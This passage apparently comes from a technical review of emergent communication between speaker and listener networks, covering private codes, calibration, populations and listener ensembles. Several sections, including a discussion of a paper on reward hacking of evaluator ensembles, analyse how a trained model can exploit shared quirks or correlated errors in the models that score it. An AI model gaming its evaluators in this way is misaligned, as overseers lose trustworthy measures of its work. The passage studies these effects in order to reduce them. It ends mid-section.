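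The captioning model and the listener both used CLIP to process images, which may explain the result. When targets were neighbouring frames from the same scene, the model produced at least two different captions in 93.7% of the cases examined. These differences in wording may reflect small differences in how CLIP represents the frames, which the listener can detect. Dessì and colleagues did not establish how this works, and they tested only one captioning model with one listener.

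This experiment suggests that if a speaker uses CLIP, a held-out listener that also uses CLIP poorly predicts what people would understand. It does not show a speaker exploiting a listener, because no reward connected the two.

The result also differs from the 2023 experiment, in which captions trained against CLIP also helped people. That experiment drew its distractors from a varied collection of web images. Nearly identical video frames have far fewer differences that a short English caption can describe, so success is more likely to depend on cues that people cannot see.

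### Short conventions that people did understand

A speaker trained in simulated games can still produce language that people understand. Vaduguru and colleagues trained one to shorten its descriptions over a conversation, as people do, and people understood the shorter descriptions.

The speaker was Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that takes images and text. Each simulated game had four images and 20 turns, and each image was the target five times. On each turn, the speaker saw the earlier turns and produced four descriptions, and a listener model guessed the target from each one. Training then made the shortest successful description more likely than the longer or unsuccessful ones.

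The listener had learned from human captions and did not change during the speaker's training. In this respect, the set-up resembles the one that failed in 2021. Yet when the speaker played new games with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by about 15%. Its descriptions of tangrams became 29% shorter, while success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people were also responding 52% faster to the speaker's descriptions.

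Several differences may explain why people could follow this speaker. One is that it learned a general habit of shortening descriptions and worked out the particular names anew in each game. For example, it dropped the words "with triangle tail" from its later descriptions of one tangram. A person who had seen the longer description could understand the shorter one, much as Krauss and Weinheimer's players could understand "martini". In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, training fixed the meaning of each string in the speaker, and a new listener saw no earlier messages that might explain it.

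People could also learn during the game, because they saw the correct image after each guess and the same four images kept returning, so earlier descriptions stayed useful. Held-out listeners in the 2021 experiment had frozen parameters and received one message at a time. Some of the difference between the two results may therefore come from people's chance to learn, regardless of the messages' quality.

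The search was also much narrower. The speaker already wrote English, and training compared only four of the speaker's descriptions on each turn, so they were unlikely to include nonsense that happened to work with the listener.

The reward for brevity was necessary but would have been harmful by itself. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker only for success, its descriptions grew by 7% over the game. When they trained one only for brevity, a separate listener model, GPT-5-mini, performed close to chance with it. Rewarding brevity also does not prevent a private code, since a single meaningless token is shorter than any English description. The speaker trained for both success and brevity produced shorter messages that worked because they reused words from descriptions that had already succeeded.

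In an earlier system, the listener adapted to the speaker. *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) paired a captioning model with human speakers and adjusted the model slightly after every turn, so that it learned each person's way of describing the images. A penalty kept its captions for other images close to what they had been. The human speaker came up with the private names, and the model became more accurate as the descriptions got shorter.

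Vaduguru and colleagues' results come from people who took part in the whole conversation, so they don't show whether an outsider could understand the final messages. Researchers could test this with Boyce and colleagues' method by showing new participants only the last description of each image and comparing their success with that of outsiders reading the last descriptions from games between people.

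## What changes when the listener learns alongside the speaker

Wang and colleagues froze their listener, so only the speaker could adapt. In many other systems, including most of Lazaridou and colleagues' games, the listener keeps learning too, and the two networks adapt to each other. A listener that learns can correct its misreadings, but it learns only from the messages its own partners send, so its confidence can become accurate for them and stay badly wrong for every other speaker.

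### Ambiguity and mismatch

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the loss a speaker and listener share is the sum of two quantities. One is the ambiguity of the speaker's messages. The other is the mismatch between the correct reading of each message and the listener's reading. (Their own names for these are the information loss and the co-adaptation loss.)

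The correct reading depends on how the speaker uses the message. Suppose that object x comes up with probability p(x), and that the speaker then sends message m with probability S(m | x). Bayes' rule gives the probability that the speaker means x when it sends m:

C(x | m) = p(x) S(m | x) / Σ_y p(y) S(m | y)

The sum runs over all the objects. If L(x | m) is the probability that the listener gives to x, the loss in one game is

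−log L(x | m) = −log C(x | m) + log( C(x | m) / L(x | m) )

The two log C terms on the right cancel, so this is only a rearrangement. Averaging over many games gives the result:

average loss = H(X | M) + average over messages of D( C(· | m) ‖ L(· | m) )

H(X | M), the ambiguity, is the uncertainty about the object that remains after reading the message with perfect knowledge of the speaker's code. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to penalise a speaker for moving away from its starting model. Here it measures the mismatch, which is zero when the listener's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

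This version applies when the listener must identify the object without a list of candidates. Rita and colleagues show that the same split holds in a reference game, where a message is ambiguous only if it could refer to more than one of the images in the game.

In a small example, two objects, a circle and a square, come up equally often, and there are two messages, "ba" and "du". The listener is 99% confident that "ba" means the circle and 99% confident that "du" means the square. The table shows how this listener does with four speakers.

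| Speaker | How it uses "ba" | Listener's accuracy | Ambiguity | Mismatch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | For 90% of circles and 10% of squares | 90% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Matching | For every circle and no squares | 100% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reversed | For every square and no circles | 0% | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Random | For half of each | 50% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

Only the speaker can reduce the ambiguity, but either network can reduce the mismatch. The listener could adapt to the careless speaker by lowering its confidence to 90%, which would remove the mismatch and leave a loss of 0.33. The speaker could instead use "ba" for every circle and no squares, which would lower the loss to 0.01 without any change in the listener.

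### Calibration depends on the speaker

The mismatch is a form of calibration error, measured on one speaker's messages. The listener is overconfident with the careless speaker because it is 99% confident but right 90% of the time. If the speaker conforms by adopting the matching code, the listener is still 99% confident but is now right about 99% of the time, so it is no longer overconfident.

A listener can therefore finish training well calibrated for its partner but overconfident with a stranger. With the random speaker, this listener is 99% confident and right half the time, and with the reversed speaker it is always wrong. A claim that a listener is well calibrated is incomplete unless it states whose messages the listener was reading.

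The mismatch is a stricter measure than the expected calibration error because it compares probabilities message by message. Suppose two messages are equally common, and the listener gives 90% to its favourite object for each, but is right 100% of the time about one and 80% about the other. Its average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the expected calibration error is zero, but the mismatch is 0.07. A listener with zero mismatch is also calibrated in the ordinary sense on that speaker's messages.

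The same split applies to the failure with a frozen listener. The large-vocabulary speaker's strings had little ambiguity, because the training listener could decode most of them even in new games. Nearly all of a held-out listener's loss would therefore come from mismatch.

A frozen listener at least keeps the meanings of its words fixed. If the listener learned instantly, the mismatch would always be zero, and every unambiguous code would earn a perfect score, including the reversed one. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' translation network could write "punk" for "child" without losing reward because its partner was also learning.

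### Overfitting between partners

Real listeners learn gradually and from limited data, so they can also memorise. Rita and colleagues tested this with objects that have six attributes, each with ten possible values. The networks trained on 4,000 of the one million possible objects. The speaker described each object in up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and the listener had to recover all six values. The symbols had no meaning at the start.

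The researchers separated the two parts of the loss by freezing both networks and training a new listener on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The new listener's remaining loss estimates the ambiguity, and any additional loss in the original listener is mismatch.

The ambiguity quickly fell to almost zero for both training objects and new ones, so the speaker was giving different objects different messages. The mismatch kept falling on training objects but rose on new ones as training went on. Rita and colleagues call this co-adaptation overfitting, meaning that the speaker and listener have agreed on what the messages mean for the training objects but not for others. They do not report the listener's confidence, but Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in classifiers that were growing overconfident, with loss rising on new examples while it fell on training examples.

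They then changed how the listener trained and measured how well the resulting code generalised. They again had a new listener learn the code from the training objects and then decode messages about new ones. Guessing would recover 10% of the attribute values.

| Training of the original listener | Attribute values a new listener recovers | Original listener's mismatch on new objects |
|---|---|---|
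| Continuous, alongside the speaker | 58% | 4.64 |
| Continuous, with dropout | 64% | 4.86 |
| Continuous, with weight decay | 72% | 4.29 |
| Continuous, with weight decay and without layer normalisation | 87% | 2.12 |
| Restarted after each speaker update, with early stopping | 95% | 1.10 |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network. Early stopping ends training when performance on a separate set of objects stops improving. With almost no ambiguity, a mismatch of 4.64 means the listener typically gives the correct object, out of a million possible objects, a probability of about 1%. A mismatch of 1.10 corresponds to about 33%.

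Unlike the continuous listener, the listener in the last row starts from scratch after every change to the speaker and also stops training early. Rita and colleagues separated these two effects in another set of runs by restarting the listener each time but training it for a fixed number of steps. Between 50 and 250 steps, the code generalised almost perfectly. Beyond 250, the networks still did perfectly on the training objects, but performance on new ones collapsed. So restarting doesn't help by itself, and the listener has to stop training before it memorises.

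Similar limits on the speaker had much less effect. Weight decay on the speaker alone raised the score from 58% to 62%. When the listener already had weight decay, adding it to the speaker raised the score from 72% to 74%, and in the best of the continuous conditions the score fell from 87% to 82%. Rita and colleagues conclude that the listener is the main source of the overfitting.

A speaker benefits from having to suit its listener, provided that the listener has learned a general rule and not a list of examples. Removing the mismatch from the speaker's loss and rewarding the speaker only for being unambiguous made generalisation 15 points lower than with the ordinary loss.

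Early stopping also helped with photographs, in a reference game with 1,000 candidates. The listener scores images by the dot product of embeddings, as Wang and colleagues' listener does. With about 2,100 training photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, early stopping raised success on new images from 39% to 69%. With the full training set, success rose only from 94% to 97%, because a listener trained on plenty of data memorises less.

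These scores describe a listener that has trained on the speaker's messages. They show that a code is easy to learn, which is a weaker property than being understood by listeners without that training, and a listener that knew only English would still have to guess what the messages meant.

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, had earlier tried replacing the listener. Their game has 32 objects, each with a colour and a shape, and 64 possible messages of two symbols, which allows about 5 × 10^53 unambiguous codes. Very few of these codes are systematic, meaning that one symbol gives the colour and the other gives the shape, but listeners learn systematic codes much faster than random ones.

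Li and Bowling trained some speakers with the same listener for 300,000 steps and gave others a new, untrained listener every 6,000 steps. Both groups ended with about 97% success. Each code's score measured how closely similarity between messages tracked similarity between objects, where 1 is a perfectly systematic code. The score fell to 0.51 with a permanent listener and rose to 0.59 with replacements, and new listeners learned the codes from the replacement group faster.

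They expected that replacing listeners in a group one at a time would add to this pressure, but the score was 0.57 with two listeners and 0.56 with ten. It returned to 0.59 when all the listeners were replaced at once. The speaker apparently changed its code only when it lost most of its reward, and with ten listeners, nine still understood the code after each replacement.

### Why a population can keep many languages

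The loss doesn't require a population of learning networks to settle on a common code, even though a speaker with several partners can't rely on the quirks of one. Suppose one speaker uses "ba" for the circle and "du" for the square, while another uses "ki" and "mo". A listener that has learned all four words interprets both speakers perfectly, so training can't reduce the loss any further, even though the speakers have no words in common.

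Speakers are under pressure to agree only when their codes conflict. If both use "ba" and "du" but with opposite meanings, each word is uninformative to a listener that can't identify the speaker. The listener's loss can't fall below 0.69 until one speaker changes its code.

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, found separate languages of this kind. They trained populations of ten networks in reference games where each message was one symbol from a vocabulary of 100. In some populations, five networks always spoke and five always listened, while in others every network did both. They measured agreement as the probability that two speakers would choose the same symbol for the same target among the same images.

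| Images | Success, fixed roles | Agreement, fixed roles | Success, both roles | Agreement, both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | 97.4% | 5.8% | 99.1% | 93.2% |
| Everyday objects (ManyNames) | 97.9% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 88.5% | 13.8% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Everyday scenes (MSCOCO) | 82.6% | 10.1% | 96.5% | 81.9% |

With fixed roles, the listeners had learned each speaker's own language. When Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population on faces until they reached 95% success, agreement was 16% with fixed roles and 74% with both roles, so unequal success doesn't explain the gap in agreement. The population with fixed roles also needed about 20 million games to reach 95%, compared with 500,000 for the population with both roles.

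A speaker may do well with five listeners because all five have learned its habits, so success with every training partner is poor evidence of a common language.

In fixed-role populations, agreement fell as the vocabulary grew, as the collision argument predicts. Agreement on faces was 81% with 10 symbols, 18% with 100 and 6% with 500. More symbols leave each speaker more room for words of its own. A small vocabulary raised agreement, but 10 symbols were too few to play the game well. Populations in which everyone spoke and listened used 31 to 35 symbols and agreed more than 81% of the time, whether they had 35 or 500 available.

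The networks agree because each uses the same embeddings for speaking and listening, so a network that learns to interpret another's word becomes more likely to use it. The researchers strengthened this effect with an extra loss that trained the listener to imitate the speaker's choice. Without imitation, agreement on faces was 68% instead of 83%. Adding imitation to the population with fixed roles raised agreement only from 14% to 19%, so most of the difference between the two populations came from each network taking both roles.

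A common code also helped newcomers, though they still had to learn it. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to populations of 100 that had reached 95% success at naming colours. The listener needed about 10,000 games on average to learn the language of a population trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 with the strongest imitation. In the populations trained on faces, one symbol went with smiling, youth and blond hair together, a combination for which English has no single word.

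### Which partners meet, and how fast they learn

Networks that both speak and listen may still not develop a common code if they store their speaking and listening habits separately. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had simple learning programs play a game with two states, two actions and signals that the programs invented. The sender saw the state but not the receiver's action, and both learned only whether they had succeeded.

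Pairs of programs always reached the maximum reward, yet in about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the receiver never interpreted a signal the way its sender would have. Program A might use a signal to mean "red" and program B might use the same signal to mean "green", but each had learned what the other meant by it. They communicated successfully in both directions, so changing would not have raised the reward.

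The conflict appears when a third program sends that signal, because A and B respond in opposite ways. When Kondylidis and colleagues added a third program to the trained pairs, the average reward settled at 0.80. The maximum is 1, and guessing gives 0.

Three programs that all play one another from the start can't end up in this position. For A to succeed with both B and C, those two must read A's signals in the same way. The same holds for B's and C's signals. So each program must speak the way the other two listen, which is possible only if all three speak and listen alike. In the experiment, receivers interpreted 98% of signals as their senders would have, and a fourth program joined without trouble.

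The argument fails if some pairs never play together. When two of the three programs played only with the third, the figure fell back to 50%, and it did not recover when the restriction was later lifted. Four programs split into two groups had the same problem. More partners helped only when the network of contacts made all the programs adopt one shared system of habits.

Incomplete contact may also explain an odd result in *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019), which compared populations of two, six and ten networks. Networks from the larger populations did better with new partners than networks trained in a single pair, but those from the population of six did better than those from the population of ten. Each speaker had four training sessions, so no speaker in the population of ten could meet all five listeners. These results are preliminary and come from four test pairs. In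 the test, the new partners kept only their image encoders and could learn a fresh language, so the results provide little evidence about the codes themselves.

A larger population alone may not help, even when every speaker can meet every listener. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) found that when all members learned at the same speed, agreement between speakers, consistency, systematic structure and generalisation stayed level or got worse as populations grew.

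They then varied how often each network updated. Fast speakers with slow listeners developed consistent, systematic codes on which the speakers agreed. Slow speakers with fast listeners developed inconsistent, unsystematic codes that differed between speakers. The two parts of the loss explain the second result. A fast listener keeps the mismatch near zero whatever the speaker does, so any unambiguous code gives a low loss. A slow listener changes too little to follow the speaker, so the speaker has to find the few messages that already work.

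In populations with a mixture of learning speeds, size did help. As populations grew from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each, the measure of systematic structure rose by 22% and the speakers came close to full agreement. The researchers suggest that a few very slow listeners constrain everyone else. However, the best code from a small population with well-chosen speeds was still better than any from the large mixed populations.

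A listener that learns slowly does not prevent exploitation. In the limit it is frozen, and a speaker can search for the messages it already rewards, as Wang and colleagues' speaker did. Several speakers may agree on a code because they have all found the same listener's quirks. This did no harm in Rita, Strub and colleagues' game because the symbols had no earlier meanings to lose.

Another approach restricts which networks adapt to each other. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, attribute the poor results of ordinary populations to listeners that adapt to every speaker. They divided the networks into speaker–listener pairs and limited adaptation across pairs. To communicate successfully outside its own pair, a speaker then has to move towards the other speakers' codes. The populations developed fewer separate languages, and their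 members communicated better with networks they had not trained with.

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, suspect a different weakness. The members of a fixed population differ at first only in their random initialisation, and with enough training they may all converge on the same private conventions. The researchers instead keep earlier versions of each speaker and listener as training partners and add new ones over time. They also continue to train on human captions, so the method's success with human partners can't be credited to the changing population alone.

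### More listeners and the meanings of colour words

A population can also agree on a code and move away from English together. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, started with networks that had learned colour words from the human players in the Colors dataset. A speaker then played reference games with 1, 5 or 30 listeners. The listeners had all learned from the same human examples, and they kept learning during the games.

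Zhang and colleagues measured the convexity and semantic drift of the speaker's words. Convexity is how compact a word's range of colours is. To calculate it, they took the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of those colours and found the share of it that the word covers, so a word for two distant patches of colour scores low. Semantic drift is the distance between a word's typical colour in the speaker's usage and in human usage.

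| Training | Accuracy | Colour words in use | Convexity | Semantic drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 87% | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
| Games with 1 listener | 94% | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| Games with 5 listeners | 93% | 23.6 | 0.28 | 42.0 |
| Games with 30 listeners | 92% | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.2 |

The games improved accuracy but roughly quadrupled the drift. Adding listeners brought convexity close to the human figure of 0.32, which supports the idea that odd, scattered meanings are harder to maintain with many partners. It also moved the words further from what people mean by them, which is possible because a category can be regular but in the wrong place.

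The speaker played 30 rounds of training in every condition, with one listener after another. In the condition with 30 listeners, each played one round before being replaced by another newly trained on the human examples. The speaker still departed from the human meanings, which is surprising because a constant supply of listeners trained on them should have prevented this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that communicating with a group favours consistency within the group over similarity to human usage. In this design, having more listeners also meant spending less time with each, so the two effects can't be separated.

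Drift also depended on how well the networks had learned the rarer words beforehand. Zhang and colleagues repeated the human examples of rare colour words until each word had at least 200. Drift after the games fell to 27.1 with one listener, 28.5 with five and 27.7 with thirty. Repeating the examples almost eliminated the disadvantage of having many listeners, and it reduced drift more than any change in the number of partners did.

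## Training the speaker against several listeners

When listeners keep learning, a whole group of them can move away from English together. Wang and colleagues instead trained up to 30 listeners separately, each with its own random initialisation and set of games, then froze them all and rewarded the speaker for being understood by the ensemble. The listeners agree about "red" because each of them learned the word from captions, but they interpret "Pagan" differently because none of them learned it.

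### How averaging removes the reward for a private code

The ensemble's probability for the target is the average of the listeners' probabilities:

L(t | u) = (1/n) Σ_j L_j(t | u)

Here n is the number of listeners and L_j is listener j's probability. The speaker's loss is still −log L(t | û).

Suppose a nonsense string makes one of 30 listeners 99% confident in the target, while the other 29 each give the target a probability of one third. Against the first listener alone, the speaker's loss would be 0.01. Against the ensemble, the target's probability is (0.99 + 29 × 0.333) / 30, or about 36%, and the loss is 1.04, barely better than the 1.10 for an uninformative message. If every listener gives the target 91% for "the red circle", the loss for that phrase is still 0.09, which is now much lower than the loss for the nonsense string.

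The other 29 listeners may well be confident too. If each favours one of the three images at random, about ten of the 30 will favour the target, and the average is again about one third. About one string in 5,000 would, by chance, lead at least 20 of the 30 listeners to favour the target, for a loss of about 0.41, and about five in 10^15 would lead all of them to favour it.

Training against an ensemble makes private codes much harder to find, but doesn't rule them out. Of the 10^47 possible messages, an enormous number would persuade all 30 listeners, but a speaker that sends 1.5 million messages during training would almost never find one by chance. A speaker that follows the gradient might still find one, because each additional listener it persuades lowers the loss. A thirty-first listener would still have to guess what that message meant.

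### Three ways to combine listeners

Instead of averaging the probabilities, researchers could average the listeners' separate losses, or use only the loss from the listener that understands the message worst:

- **Log of the average:** −log( (1/n) Σ_j L_j )
- **Average of the logs:** −(1/n) Σ_j log L_j
- **Worst listener:** −log( min_j L_j )

The table compares them for 30 listeners. A supporter gives the target a probability of 99%, while a dissenter gives it 0.5% and gives another image 99%.

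| Message | Log of the average | Average of the logs | Worst listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red circle", 91% from every listener | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Every listener undecided | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 supporter, 29 undecided | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| 10 supporters, 20 dissenters | 1.10 | 3.54 | 5.30 |
| 29 supporters, 1 dissenter | 0.04 | 0.19 | 5.30 |

With 10 supporters and 20 dissenters, the log of the average is the same as for a message that leaves every listener undecided, even though two thirds of the listeners are confidently wrong. The average of the logs is about three times as high, because each confident error adds 5.3 to the sum. In the last row, the log of the average gives a lower loss for the string with 29 supporters than for "the red circle", while the other two losses are lower for the English phrase.

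The choice of loss also affects what the speaker learns next. Suppose a small change to the string with 20 dissenters doubles one dissenter's probability for the target, from 0.5% to 1%. The loss based on the average of the logs falls by 0.023, but the loss based on the log of the average falls by only 0.0005, because it gives more weight to listeners that already favour the target. The worst-listener loss doesn't change, since the other 19 dissenters are still at 0.5%.

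Using the average of the logs also makes training more practical, because the speaker needs a response from only one randomly chosen listener per message instead of all 30. The speaker gets the same adjustment on average, although its training is noisier.

Taking the loss from whichever listener does worst on each caption can penalise good English. Each of the listeners that Wang and colleagues trained was right on at least 92% of ordinary captions. If each were right on exactly 92% and their errors were independent, all 30 would be right on only about 8% of captions, and the rest could get a high loss. Real listeners probably make many of their errors on the same difficult games, which would reduce this problem.

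*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to add log probabilities when an output has to pass several tests. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is the product of the separate chances, and adding the logs of those chances is equivalent to multiplying them. In the paper's example, one answer has a 90% chance of passing each of two tests, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The first is much more likely to pass both (81% compared with 45%). But adding the raw scores behind these probabilities gives the two answers the same total, because the second answer's high score makes up for its low one.

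Averaging the listeners' raw scores before the softmax would have the same weakness. Suppose one listener scores the target 60 points above both distractors and the other 29 listeners score all three candidates equally. The average lead is 2 points, which gives the target a probability of 0.79. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.36, because no listener can contribute more than one thirtieth to the average.

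*Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) describes a sender trained on the average of three receivers' losses to make its messages widely decodable. The receivers learn during training and restart from scratch every 40 passes through the data. The method therefore favours codes that are easy to learn, whereas training against frozen listeners favours words whose meanings those listeners already share.

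### What the ensemble changed in the messages

Wang and colleagues trained speakers against ensembles of 1, 10, 20 and 30 listeners, averaging the listeners' probabilities. They plotted accuracies averaged over ten runs. As the ensemble grew, the gap between accuracy with the training listeners and with held-out listeners closed, and the speaker still succeeded in new games.

The speaker also used more words from the ShapeWorld captions, which made up 1.0% of its tokens when it trained with one listener and 48.4% when it trained with 30. The paper gives a margin of 12.3 percentage points for the 48.4% figure. If this is a standard error, as in the paper's accuracy table, the standard deviation across the ten runs was about 39 points, and some runs must have used mostly ShapeWorld words while others used very few. Training with several listeners may therefore have worked much better in some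 runs than in others.

The new messages were also repetitive. For the target the dataset describes as "red shape", the speaker sent "rect rect rect rect", where "rect" is presumably a fragment of "rectangle". For "gray shape", it sent "gray gray gray". A person could probably use these messages, unlike the earlier strings of "suppressed" and "Pagan", but they are still not ordinary English. The loss doesn't penalize repetition, and if all the listeners respond well to repeated words, averaging them won't discourage it.

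Distances between word embeddings give only weak support for the improvement. The average distance from the correct caption was 10.4 for the ensemble-trained speaker, compared with 13.0 for the failed speaker and 9.2 for the speaker with the small vocabulary. Repeated words can distort this measure, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the distance using only the first word of each message. By that measure, the ensemble-trained speaker (8.5) was hardly closer to the captions than the failed one (8.7).

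### Why dropout did not help

Training an ensemble of 30 networks takes a lot of compute, so Wang and colleagues also tried to approximate one by averaging up to 30 runs of a single network with 10% dropout. Held-out listeners still couldn't interpret the speaker correctly, however many runs were averaged.

All 30 runs use the same token embeddings, so if "Pagan" happened to push the network towards red circles, it would usually do so in every run.

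Dropout can have little effect on a listener's confidence. Suppose a nonsense string gives the target a 5-point lead over both distractors, with 100 units contributing 0.05 points each. Dropout removes about ten of these units and scales up the others to compensate. On most runs, the lead stays between 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the target's probability stays between 98% and 99%. Averaging 30 such runs gives about the same confidence as a single run. A separately trained network, however, has different embeddings for the same tokens and could assign the highest probability to another image.

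Switching off more units might produce more disagreement, but it would also make the listener worse at ordinary captions. Wang and colleagues tried switching off 20% and 30% of units. The listener stayed accurate at both rates, and the speaker's results stayed within the margin of error.

### An ensemble also learns from more data

Wang and colleagues trained each listener on a different set of 15,000 games. If the sets did not overlap, 30 listeners learned from 450,000 games in total, compared with 15,000 for the single listener. The ensemble's advantage could therefore come partly from the additional data.

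Training the listeners on more captions probably doesn't explain why the speaker used less nonsense, because the extra captions contain the same few words and would leave "Pagan" just as unfamiliar. It could explain part of the rise in accuracy with held-out listeners, since the training listeners would make fewer mistakes about ordinary words for the speaker to exploit.

Two experiments that the paper does not report would separate these explanations. One would train a single listener on all 450,000 games. The other would train 30 listeners on the same 15,000 games, from different random initialisations. If disagreement between the listeners is what matters, the 30 listeners should still prevent the private code and the single listener should not.

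### How many independent listeners an ensemble is worth

Averaging listeners' scores works best when the listeners make unrelated errors. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse the case where errors are correlated. They study judges, models that score other models' answers, but the mathematics also applies to averaged listener scores.

Suppose there are J listeners, each with an error of variance σ², and the average correlation between two listeners' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of J terms of σ² and J(J − 1) terms of ρσ², divided by J²:

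variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With independent errors, J listeners would have a variance of σ²/J. The correlated ensemble is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent listeners. At ρ = 0.3, 30 listeners are worth 30 / 9.7, or about three.

| Correlation between errors | 10 listeners | 30 listeners | 100 listeners | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | none |
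| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the listeners' errors have a correlation of ρ, adding more listeners can never make the group worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 30 listeners to 100 adds almost nothing, while reducing the correlation to 0.1 more than doubles the value of the original 30. The formula also accounts for the failure of dropout. If the errors on 30 dropout runs of the same network had a correlation of 0.95, the runs would be worth 1.05 independent listeners.

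Correlations above 0.3 occur in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language-model judges, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

Wang and colleagues do not report how correlated their listeners' errors are, and the correlation probably depends on the messages. For strings of untrained tokens, the listeners' random embeddings should make their errors almost independent, so 30 listeners may be nearly as useful as 30 fully independent ones. For familiar words used in odd ways, listeners trained on similar captions may make many of the same errors. This could be why the ensemble greatly reduced the nonsense but still accepted "gray gray gray".

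The choice of models can matter more than their number, as a related experiment shows. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) searched for five-token prompts that make language models complete facts, such as where Dante was born. Prompts found with one model usually worked less well on others. The researchers then searched with two models, one to propose prompts and another to choose among them.

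| Models used in the search | Average accuracy across 15 models |
|---|---|
| BERT-base alone | 26.9% |
| T5-large alone | 18.9% |
| GPT-2-medium alone | 18.9% |
| BERT-base proposes, T5-large chooses | 29.5% |
| T5-large proposes, GPT-2-medium chooses | 16.0% |

The best pair also raised the share of real English words in the prompts to 86%, from 82% with BERT-base alone and 72% with T5-large alone. But the other pair in the table did worse than either of its models alone, so adding a second model doesn't always make prompts more general. The two models also had different roles in the search, so the setup is less like an ensemble that averages its members.

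### Errors that every listener shares

High disagreement in an ensemble can warn that a message is unreliable, but low disagreement doesn't show that it is clear. Afrin and Shihab prove this by writing each judge's score as

score = true quality + error

leaving out constant differences between judges. Now add any amount h to the true quality and subtract h from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, so the scores alone can't show whether an answer is good or the judges are all overrating it.

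If all 30 listeners give the target a probability of 95%, the message may be clear English or a string that they all misread in the same way. The probabilities are identical in both cases, so no measure of disagreement calculated from them can distinguish the two.

An ensemble whose listeners disagree more can even have a more accurate average score. Suppose each listener's error has a shared part and an independent part. In one ensemble of 30, the shared part has variance 1 and the independent part has variance 0.1. In another, there is no shared part and the independent part has variance 10. The second ensemble disagrees about 100 times as much, measured by the average squared distance from the mean score. Yet the variance of its average error is 0.33, compared with 1.00 for the first, because its errors largely cancel out.

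Detecting an error that all the listeners share requires outside information, such as whether people understand the message, but that information can also be noisy. If researchers treat one person's answers as the truth, that person's mistakes look like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside sources corrects this distortion if the sources' errors are independent of each other and of the listeners' errors.

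### How search magnifies what is left

Even a small remaining error can matter when the speaker searches for messages that exploit it. If a search picks the highest-scoring of K candidates, Afrin and Shihab show that the average score overstates the winner's true quality by at most about

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. This assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a bell curve, and it leaves out any constant offset in the scores.

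If a single listener's error has a variance of 1, then v is 0.32 for 30 listeners at ρ = 0.3. The limit on the overstatement is 2.1 after 1,000 candidates and 3.0 after 1.5 million. This is a large improvement over a single listener, which would reach a limit of 3.0 after only about 100 candidates. But if the errors were independent, the limit for 30 listeners would be below 1 even after 1.5 million candidates.

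These figures are only a guide to what happens when a speaker trains, because a listener's errors are much larger for nonsense than for English, and a speaker that follows the gradient chooses new messages based on how the listeners responded to earlier ones. The limit still holds for this kind of search if the errors remain equally well behaved given all the earlier messages and responses. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a model and its judges change together.

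They also tested four real judges from three model families, which were worth only about 1.5 independent judges when there were 32 candidate answers per question. For one of the models that wrote the answers, the overstatement fell from 1.19 with one judge to 0.80 with four, on a standardised scale. The extra judges helped less with finding the best answer, as the loss in quality compared with the best available answer fell only from 1.80 to 1.62.

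In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Ranking answers by their average score selected a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, and ranking them by their lowest score did so for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. None of the rules tested was clearly better than the average. A perfect selector would have reached about 37%, so every rule missed many problems for which a correct answer was available.

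Averaging five judges improved on single judges by 2.8 percentage points. The test is too small to show that combination rules are equally good, particularly because the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems on a typical try. It is also weak evidence about training a speaker, where thousands of adjustments can exploit differences between rules that hardly matter when choosing among 32 answers.

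### Rewarding success with one listener and failure with another

Listeners can also have opposite effects on the reward. Singh and colleagues subtracted the second listener's accuracy from the first's:

reward = accuracy of listener 1 − accuracy of listener 2

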